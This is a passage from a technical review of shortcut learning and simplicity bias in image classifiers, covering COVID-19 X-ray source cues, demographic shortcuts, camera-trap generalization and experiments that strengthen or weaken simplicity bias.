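| Zhang and colleagues | Different | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.502 |
| Zhang and colleagues | The same | 0.734 | 0.525 | 0.837 |
| Ben Ahmed and colleagues | Germany and the US | 1.00 | – | 0.38 |
| Ben Ahmed and colleagues | Two collections from one Spanish region | 0.96 | – | 0.63 |

When each class came from a different source, covering the lungs made no difference. Maguolo and Nanni (2020) had found the same earlier in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images* by blacking out the center of the images. In one run, the network trained on QaTa-COV19 labeled every BIMCV image positive, probably because some of its positive training images but none of its negative ones came from BIMCV.

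The score of 0.837 may be inflated. It is higher than the same network's in-distribution score, and the two datasets share positive images, so the network may have trained on some of the test images.

Taking both classes from the same region did not remove the cue. DeGrave and colleagues also found a large drop in performance when they trained on the two Spanish collections. One came from a single hospital and the other from several, and they covered different periods. In an interview for Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, two of the researchers recommend that every hospital in a study supply both positive and negative images.

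### How closely COVID-19 X-rays resemble Dominoes

The COVID-19 datasets are the closest natural match to MNIST-CIFAR. They come from few sources, and the way people collected the data created a cue that predicts the label perfectly. The network trained on QaTa-COV19 did no better than chance on BIMCV, where the source no longer separates the classes, just as networks did no better than chance on MNIST-CIFAR when researchers scrambled the digit.

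The intended feature is weaker in the medical data than in MNIST-CIFAR. A network can learn to classify the photographs in MNIST-CIFAR accurately, but signs of COVID-19 gave an AUC of only 0.734 on BIMCV. An image's source is more predictive than those signs and probably simpler, so even a learner with no simplicity bias would prefer it. The pneumonia data have the same problem to a lesser degree. Not all of the harm in these cases can therefore be attributed to simplicity bias.

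Another difference is that the source of an image leaves many traces in it, such as markers, borders, contrast and the patient's position. Cropping to the lungs removes only some of them. The traces are redundant, but because they share a cause, they can all fail together at a new hospital. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* describes networks that learned other cues of this kind, such as whether a patient was a child or an adult, or was lying down or standing up.

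It is also unclear whether the networks' features did not encode the signs of COVID-19 or the last layer did not use them. Ben Ahmed and colleagues improved accuracy on new sources by fine-tuning on 80 images per class. But each class again came from its own source, so the network may only have learned to tell the new sources apart.

### Age, race and sex

A patient's age, race or sex can also act as a cue. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from Boston and tested them on five other collections from the US, Spain and Vietnam. A linear classifier could predict age, race and sex from the networks' features. Networks that encoded these traits more strongly also had larger differences in error rates between groups, with correlations from 0.59 to 0.82. The share of enlarged hearts that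 ordinary networks missed differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100.

This does not prove that the networks used age as a shortcut, because even an ideal classifier may miss more cases of a disease in a group where it is rarer, as with the blond men in CelebA. Stronger evidence is that methods designed to remove demographic shortcuts closed the gaps on the Boston data with little loss of AUC.

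Those improvements often failed to carry over to other hospitals. Networks with a higher AUC in Boston also had a higher AUC elsewhere, but the correlation between group differences in Boston and those elsewhere ranged from 0.98 to −0.50, and it was negative for 5 of the 16 combinations of task and trait. One network trained at Stanford wrongly declared men and women healthy at nearly the same rate there. In Boston, the rate was 3.9 points higher than at Stanford for women and 0.8 points higher for men. An average over both groups would partly hide this change, much as an average hides the X-ray subsets that OODSelect found.

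Yang and colleagues did not measure how hard these traits are to learn. Networks infer them from medical images far better than radiologists do, so the traits are not simple for people. The results therefore provide little evidence about simplicity bias.

### Animals at new camera locations

Motion-triggered wildlife cameras stay in one place, so the background barely changes between pictures, and each location has its own mix of species. A network could therefore learn to associate a particular rock with coyotes. To test how well recognition transfers to new locations, Beery and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained network on photographs from ten locations in the American Southwest. They then tested it on photographs taken on other days at those locations and on photographs from nine new locations in the same region with the same species.

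| Input | Error, familiar locations | Error, new locations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 19.1% | 41.0% | 22.0 points |
| Cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% | 11.4 points |

Cropping halved the difference, which fits the idea that backgrounds mislead the network. But cropping also makes the animal larger in the image, and the error rate at new locations was still more than double the rate at familiar ones. Lighting, camera type and distance vary between locations too. The researchers illustrate two failures, in which the network mistook a bobcat for a cat and a bobcat in an unusual pose for a raccoon. Neither mistake obviously involves the background. Because the researchers did not move animals from one background to another, we don't know how much of the drop in accuracy the background caused, or whether it was simpler to learn than the animals.

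Training on more images from the same locations did little to improve accuracy at new ones. Accuracy on cropped animals was 80.6% with a quarter of each location's training images, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. Detecting animals transferred to new locations better than identifying their species did, and the gap in detection accuracy between familiar and new locations almost disappeared when the detector could use the clearest frame in a burst.

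Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, attribute severe drops in performance in new regions to unfamiliar species as well as changed backgrounds. Researchers still use the Southwest photographs to test models across regions. *WildIng* (2026), for example, pairs them with pictures from the Serengeti.

### Estimating how often such failures happen

Published failures show that severe harm can occur without a planted cue, but they are a poor guide to its frequency. Suppose that 5% of models fail severely and that researchers are 20 times as likely to write about a model if it does. The share of failures among published cases would then be

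(0.05 × 20) / (0.05 × 20 + 0.95) ≈ 0.51

Many of the failures also involve models that hospitals may never have used. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites a review from a year into the pandemic that found a lack of clinically viable models, and names shortcut learning as a major reason.

The way people assemble a dataset probably has a large effect on whether it contains spurious cues. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports a search for two cues, sharpness and contrast, in four COVID-19 datasets. Both were present in COVIDx, which computer scientists assembled, but neither was present in the three datasets that medical professionals curated. Four datasets are too few to estimate the size of the effect, and the search could have missed other cues.

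Failures can also go unnoticed. *Evolving and Novel Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Thoracic Imaging* cites a finding that most studies of diagnostic AI lacked external validation, and Yang and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration does not require it. *Artificial Intelligence in the Detection, Characterization, and Management of Renal Masses* likewise reports that most kidney imaging studies use data from one hospital. It also describes an MRI model that did worse on scanners from other manufacturers, though unfamiliar images could explain that without any spurious cue. Even an external test can miss a cue that also works at the second hospital, as DeGrave and colleagues found with patient positioning.

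A fair estimate would start from a list of models in use and draw from it at random, before anyone knew how the models had performed. For each model, the record would need:

- the source, equipment and dates of the training images, broken down by label;
- accuracy before deployment and in use, overall and for each patient group, with labels assigned in the same way;
- how well each suspected cue predicted the label in training and in use;
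- the accuracy of a comparison model that could not exploit the cue, to separate its harm from harder images and inflated ID scores;
- how many examples a network needs to learn the cue and the intended feature separately, to show which is simpler;
- the number of people affected by the errors, and what happened to them.

The sample would also have to be fairly large. If 5% of deployed models failed severely, a random sample of 60 would still contain no failures about one time in twenty, since 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05.

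## Experiments that strengthen or weaken simplicity bias on natural data

Most of the evidence so far comes from comparing datasets or kinds of model, so other factors vary along with simplicity bias. A more direct test keeps the data and the architecture fixed, makes the bias stronger or weaker, and measures the change in OOD accuracy. Chang and Wang did this with CLIP models.

### Tuning the bias in CLIP

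One existing way to measure a network's simplicity is to blend one image gradually into another and add up the changes in the network's score. Chang and Wang object that a low total can mean either a simple function or just small outputs. They therefore split each image into frequency bands. Low frequencies carry gradual changes across the picture, and high frequencies carry fine detail. They blend one band at a time and use the ratio

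simplicity bias = sensitivity to low frequencies / sensitivity to high frequencies

The experiments changed the strength of simplicity bias in two ways. In ResNets, they replaced ReLU, the function each unit applies to its input, with a version that smooths its sharp corner. The setting β controls the smoothness, where β = 1 is ordinary ReLU and lower values are smoother. In a vision transformer (ViT), they multiplied the weights of the normalization layers by a factor γ, where values below 1 strengthen the bias and values above 1 weaken it. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, the ratio for ResNet-50 was 1.59 at β = 1 and 2.42 at β = 0.6.

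On CIFAR-10 and its two re-collected test sets, CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2, a stronger bias improved accuracy up to a point. Both ResNets had their best average at β = 0.7 and did slightly worse at 0.6. At its best setting, ResNet-50 rose from 96.0% to 96.7% on CIFAR-10, from 90.2% to 92.3% on CIFAR-10.1 and from 86.0% to 87.2% on CIFAR-10.2.

The ID gain would predict much of this OOD gain. ResNet-50's ID accuracy rose by 0.085 on the probit scale used for accuracy on the line. An equal rise on CIFAR-10.1 would have brought its accuracy there to 91.6%, accounting for two thirds of the actual improvement. The remaining 0.7 points amount to 14 images in a test set of 2,000.

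The results are less consistent on iWildCam, the wildlife photographs from new camera locations. The table gives F1 scores, which combine how many animals of a species a network finds with how often it is right when it names that species.

| Network | Bias | ID | OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Original | 42.47 | 27.41 |
| ResNet-50 | Stronger (β = 0.9) | 46.20 | 27.01 |
| ResNet-50 | Stronger still (β = 0.8) | 44.95 | 28.02 |
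| ResNet-101 | Original | 44.39 | 27.47 |
| ResNet-101 | Stronger (β = 0.9) | 48.02 | 30.93 |
| ResNet-101 | Stronger still (β = 0.8) | 47.49 | 27.84 |
| ViT-B/16 | Stronger (γ = 0.9) | 44.29 | 26.63 |
| ViT-B/16 | Original | 45.84 | 24.70 |
| ViT-B/16 | Weaker (γ = 1.1) | 46.90 | 26.55 |
| ViT-B/16 | Weaker still (γ = 1.2) | 45.28 | 26.63 |

Chang and Wang summarize these results as relative gains of 4.8%, 9.9% and 4.8% from a stronger bias. These are gains in the average of the ID and OOD scores, but calculating the ViT's gain from its scores gives 4.1%. The ViT's gain also came from a weaker bias, as they acknowledge elsewhere. ResNet-50 improved only on ID data, and its OOD score fell slightly at the same setting. Only ResNet-101 clearly improved on both ID and OOD data.

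The ViT's OOD score rose by 1.93 points both when the bias was stronger and when it was much weaker, which looks more like variation between training runs than an effect of simplicity. Still, the overall pattern fits the idea that an intermediate strength is best, though three networks are too few to confirm this. ResNet-101 started with the lowest ratio (0.57) and gained the most from a stronger bias, while the ViT started with the highest (3.18) and had its best average with a weaker one.

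However, the stronger bias at β = 0.7 reduced ResNet-50's accuracy from 41.2% to 26.6% under a standard adversarial attack, which makes tiny changes to an image to cause errors.

### A penalty on complexity

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, add simplicity to the training objective directly. They blend pairs of training images, fit a polynomial to the network's output along the way, and compute its effective degree,

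ED = Σ k · |c_k|

where c_k is the coefficient of the term of degree k. An output that changes in a straight line has only low-degree terms, while one that swings back and forth needs high-degree ones. Training then minimizes the usual loss plus λ · ED.

They fine-tuned two CLIP models on ImageNet with and without this penalty, using three random seeds. For the larger model, the penalty raised in-distribution accuracy from 81.35% to 82.19% and average accuracy on five shifted test sets from 53.69% to 55.29%. Both models improved on all five sets, which include sketches, artistic renderings and objects in unusual positions. This is stronger evidence than the iWildCam scores because the gains are consistent and mostly larger than the variation between seeds.

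The same penalty made almost no difference on MNIST-CIFAR. With the digits scrambled, accuracy was 48.05% under ordinary training and 47.95% with the penalty, and scrambling the photographs had no effect in either case. Zhang and colleagues call this a plausible failure case. But the ordinary network already relied completely on the digit, so the test could not have shown extra harm from a stronger bias. It shows only that the penalty did not reduce this reliance.

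### Less bias can help too

On images without any planted cue, researchers have also improved accuracy by weakening simplicity bias. Nguyen, Haddad and colleagues (2024), in *Changing the Training Data Distribution to Reduce Simplicity Bias Improves In-distribution Generalization*, try to make networks learn easy and hard features at more even speeds:

1. Train a network for a few passes through the data.
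2. Divide each class into two clusters according to the network's outputs.
3. Duplicate the images in the cluster with the higher loss, which tend to lack the features that networks learn early.
4. Start training again from the beginning on the enlarged dataset.

They report higher in-distribution accuracy on CIFAR-10 and several other image datasets. So one group improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 by strengthening simplicity bias, and another did so by weakening it.

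The two groups probably changed different properties of the network, rather than changing the same property in opposite directions. Chang and Wang made the network's function smoother, while Nguyen and colleagues narrowed the gap in learning speed between features, and a network could have both changes at once. Nguyen and colleagues think that networks tend to memorize examples whose features they learn late, so learning those features sooner reduces overfitting. Zhang and colleagues also connect their measure, effective degree, to overfitting. Across ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, it had a correlation of 0.94 with the gap between training and test accuracy.

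Reduced overfitting is therefore a serious alternative explanation for the OOD gains. It would raise ID accuracy, and OOD accuracy would usually rise with it, even if the network relied on spurious cues as much as before. Comparing networks with equal ID accuracy would help separate this effect from weaker reliance on spurious cues, as would testing on data where a known natural cue no longer predicts the label.

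Pretraining is another complication because the features that identify an animal may already be simple for CLIP, meaning that it needs few new examples to use them. A stronger preference for simple rules would then favor the core feature. Zhang and colleagues also trained networks from random weights, and the penalty raised accuracy from 87.80% to 90.82% on CIFAR-10 and by 0.6 to 1.4 points on ImageNet. Those are in-distribution results, so they leave open whether the out-of-distribution benefit depends on pretraining.

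The best strength of simplicity bias also varies with the type of data. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used an algorithm to design an activation function (such as ReLU) for each dataset. For image classification, the designs were barely better than ReLU, and those that started from ReLU ended up close to GeLU, a widely used smooth variant. For many tabular datasets, and for tasks that involved predicting a number, functions that made the network more complex worked better.

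On images that joined digits and photographs, an activation function designed for the photographs made the network rely more on the photographs, but with enough training it went back to relying mainly on the digits.

### Training many models to find other rules

In *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) trained many models with a penalty that forces them to differ, so that they could pick one that uses a better rule. They assume that ordinary training gives the simplest model, so models that differ from it must include more complex ones. The group later used the same diversity penalty to find inverse relations on Camelyon17.

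Their planted-cue test extends Dominoes to four blocks, taken from MNIST, SVHN (photographed house numbers), Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Every block predicts the label in training. In each test set, only one block does, and chance accuracy is 50%. The table gives the accuracy of the best model for each block. The last column shows the accuracy when only that block was informative during training.

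| Informative block | Best of 32 ordinary models | Best of 96 diverse models | Trained on that block alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.7% | 95.8% | 99.7% |
| SVHN | 50.0% | 84.7% | 89.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 51.2% | 71.7% | 77.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50.1% | 61.7% | 68.7% |

Ordinary models used only the digit, whatever their random seed. The diverse models recovered most of the attainable accuracy above chance on every block. Even on the CIFAR-10 photographs, they reached 61.7% accuracy, where chance is 50% and the attainable accuracy is 68.7%, so they recovered about 63% of the possible gain.

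The gains on natural images were much smaller. Biased Activity Recognition (BAR) trains networks to recognize six activities in photographs taken in typical places, such as climbing on rock, and tests them on photographs from other places, such as climbing on ice. PACS tests object recognition in a new visual style. The table gives OOD accuracy for collections of 64 models.

| Dataset | Training | Average model | All models combined | Best model |
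|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAR | Ordinary | 62.0% | 63.1% | 64.9% |
| BAR | Diversity penalty | 64.4% | 66.1% | 67.1% |
| BAR | Smoothness penalty | 63.7% | 64.5% | 67.0% |
| PACS | Ordinary | 82.0% | 82.0% | 82.9% |
| PACS | Diversity penalty | 82.9% | 82.5% | 84.2% |

The smoothness penalty discourages outputs that change quickly with the input, so it should favor simpler functions. It made no difference on the four-block images, but on BAR the best model trained with it matched the best model trained with the diversity penalty. BAR is therefore weak evidence that the improvement came from escaping simplicity. Teney and colleagues note that their diversity penalty can make outputs smoother as a side effect.

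The last column depends on choosing a model by its OOD accuracy, which requires labeled OOD data. Choosing the highest score also tends to overstate a model's accuracy. If 64 equally good models had test scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best would score about 2.3 points above the average. Comparing the best diverse model with the best ordinary one corrects for some of this inflation and leaves gains of 2.2 points on BAR and 1.3 on PACS. But diverse models' scores vary more, so choosing the best inflates their result more.

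Teney and colleagues took the models that did best on PACS paintings and tested them on VLCS photographs of horses and people to check whether the diverse model's advantage was luck. The diverse model had an AUC of 0.797 and the ordinary one 0.746, so the advantage was probably not just chance.

### When diversification works

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) studied two newer methods, D-BAT and DivDis, in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*. Both train models that agree on the labeled data but differ on a set of unlabeled images. The methods' success depends on r, the share of unlabeled images on which the spurious rule gives the right answer.

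With two classes, the true rule and the spurious one agree on a share r of the images and disagree on the rest. D-BAT trains its second model to disagree with the first on every image, which leads to the true rule if r is 0. DivDis trains its models to give statistically independent answers, which usually means they disagree on half the images, so it suits an r of 0.5. On MNIST-CIFAR, accuracy fell by up to 30 points when r was far from a method's best value.

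Training a second model to disagree with the first on unlabeled images is a problem for natural data, where a cue often weakens without becoming useless. Suppose a cue is still right on 80% of the unlabeled images and the first model follows it. A second model that disagreed everywhere would be right on only 20%. One that disagreed on half would be right on 70% at best, which is worse than the cue.

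Using the second-best combination of architecture and pretraining instead of the best also lowered accuracy by up to 20 points on Office-Home, a set of everyday objects in several visual styles, and on a version of Waterbirds with a perfect correlation. Training more than two models did not make up for this loss. On Waterbirds, D-BAT's best worst-group accuracy with its second-best network was 57.1%, whether it trained two models or five.

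Benoit and colleagues also prove that a large set of models can all disagree on the OOD data without any of them beating chance. Diversity therefore helps only if the network already tends to learn useful rules. Even these results assume that someone can identify the best model afterward.

### When the simplest rule is the right one

Ge, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity*, give conditions under which a preference for simplicity leads to the right rule. Let R(β) measure the complexity of a model with parameters β, for example by the sum of its squared weights. Many models may fit the training distribution equally well and still disagree elsewhere. The main premise is that the true model β* is the simplest of them. The learner minimizes

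average training loss + λ · R(β)

and the theory covers two cases:

- Fixed gap: every other model that fits equally well is more complex than β* by at least Δ > 0. The excess OOD loss then shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. Part of the bound grows as 1/Δ², so halving the gap makes that part four times as large.
- Vanishing gap: other models may be almost as simple as β*, but only if they are also very close to it. A model whose complexity exceeds that of β* by a small amount δ must lie within a distance δ^τ, where τ is at least 9. The loss then shrinks roughly as 1/n^(1 − 2/(3τ)), which is slightly slower.

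The second condition is strict. With τ = 9, a model that is more complex by 0.5 must lie within 0.5⁹ ≈ 0.002 of the true one.

To support the premise, Ge and colleagues trained a small network to copy its input on four corners of a cube, and it also copied correctly on the other four. Networks they deliberately trained to give wrong answers on those other corners had larger weights. But those networks had more to fit, and the researchers chose the wrong answers themselves, so the comparison doesn't rule out a wrong rule that is simpler than copying. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) notes that accounts of why networks generalize define the simplicity of individual models but do not prove that simplicity leads to generalization. Ge and colleagues supply a proof by assuming that the true model is the simplest.

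MNIST-CIFAR breaks this premise by design. The digit rule and the photograph rule both fit the training distribution perfectly, and the digit rule is simpler. If the photograph defines the label, the gap is negative and the learner learns the digit rule, however much data it has. If the digit defined the label, the same training images would satisfy the premise, so the images alone can't be used to determine whether it holds.

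The premise compares only models that fit the data as well as possible, so it excludes a rule based on a cue with exceptions, such as a digit that is right 99% of the time when the photograph is always right. In the theory, λ falls as the dataset grows, and with enough data the digit's simplicity can no longer make up for its errors. This agrees with the compression account of Marty and colleagues, in which the preferred feature depends on the amount of data.

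The theory also doesn't cover many natural cues because Ge and colleagues assume that the probability of each label, given the whole input, stays the same after the shift. This assumption fails for the blurred hare or rabbit, where even the best rule for the training region can fail in the new one, whether or not it is simple.
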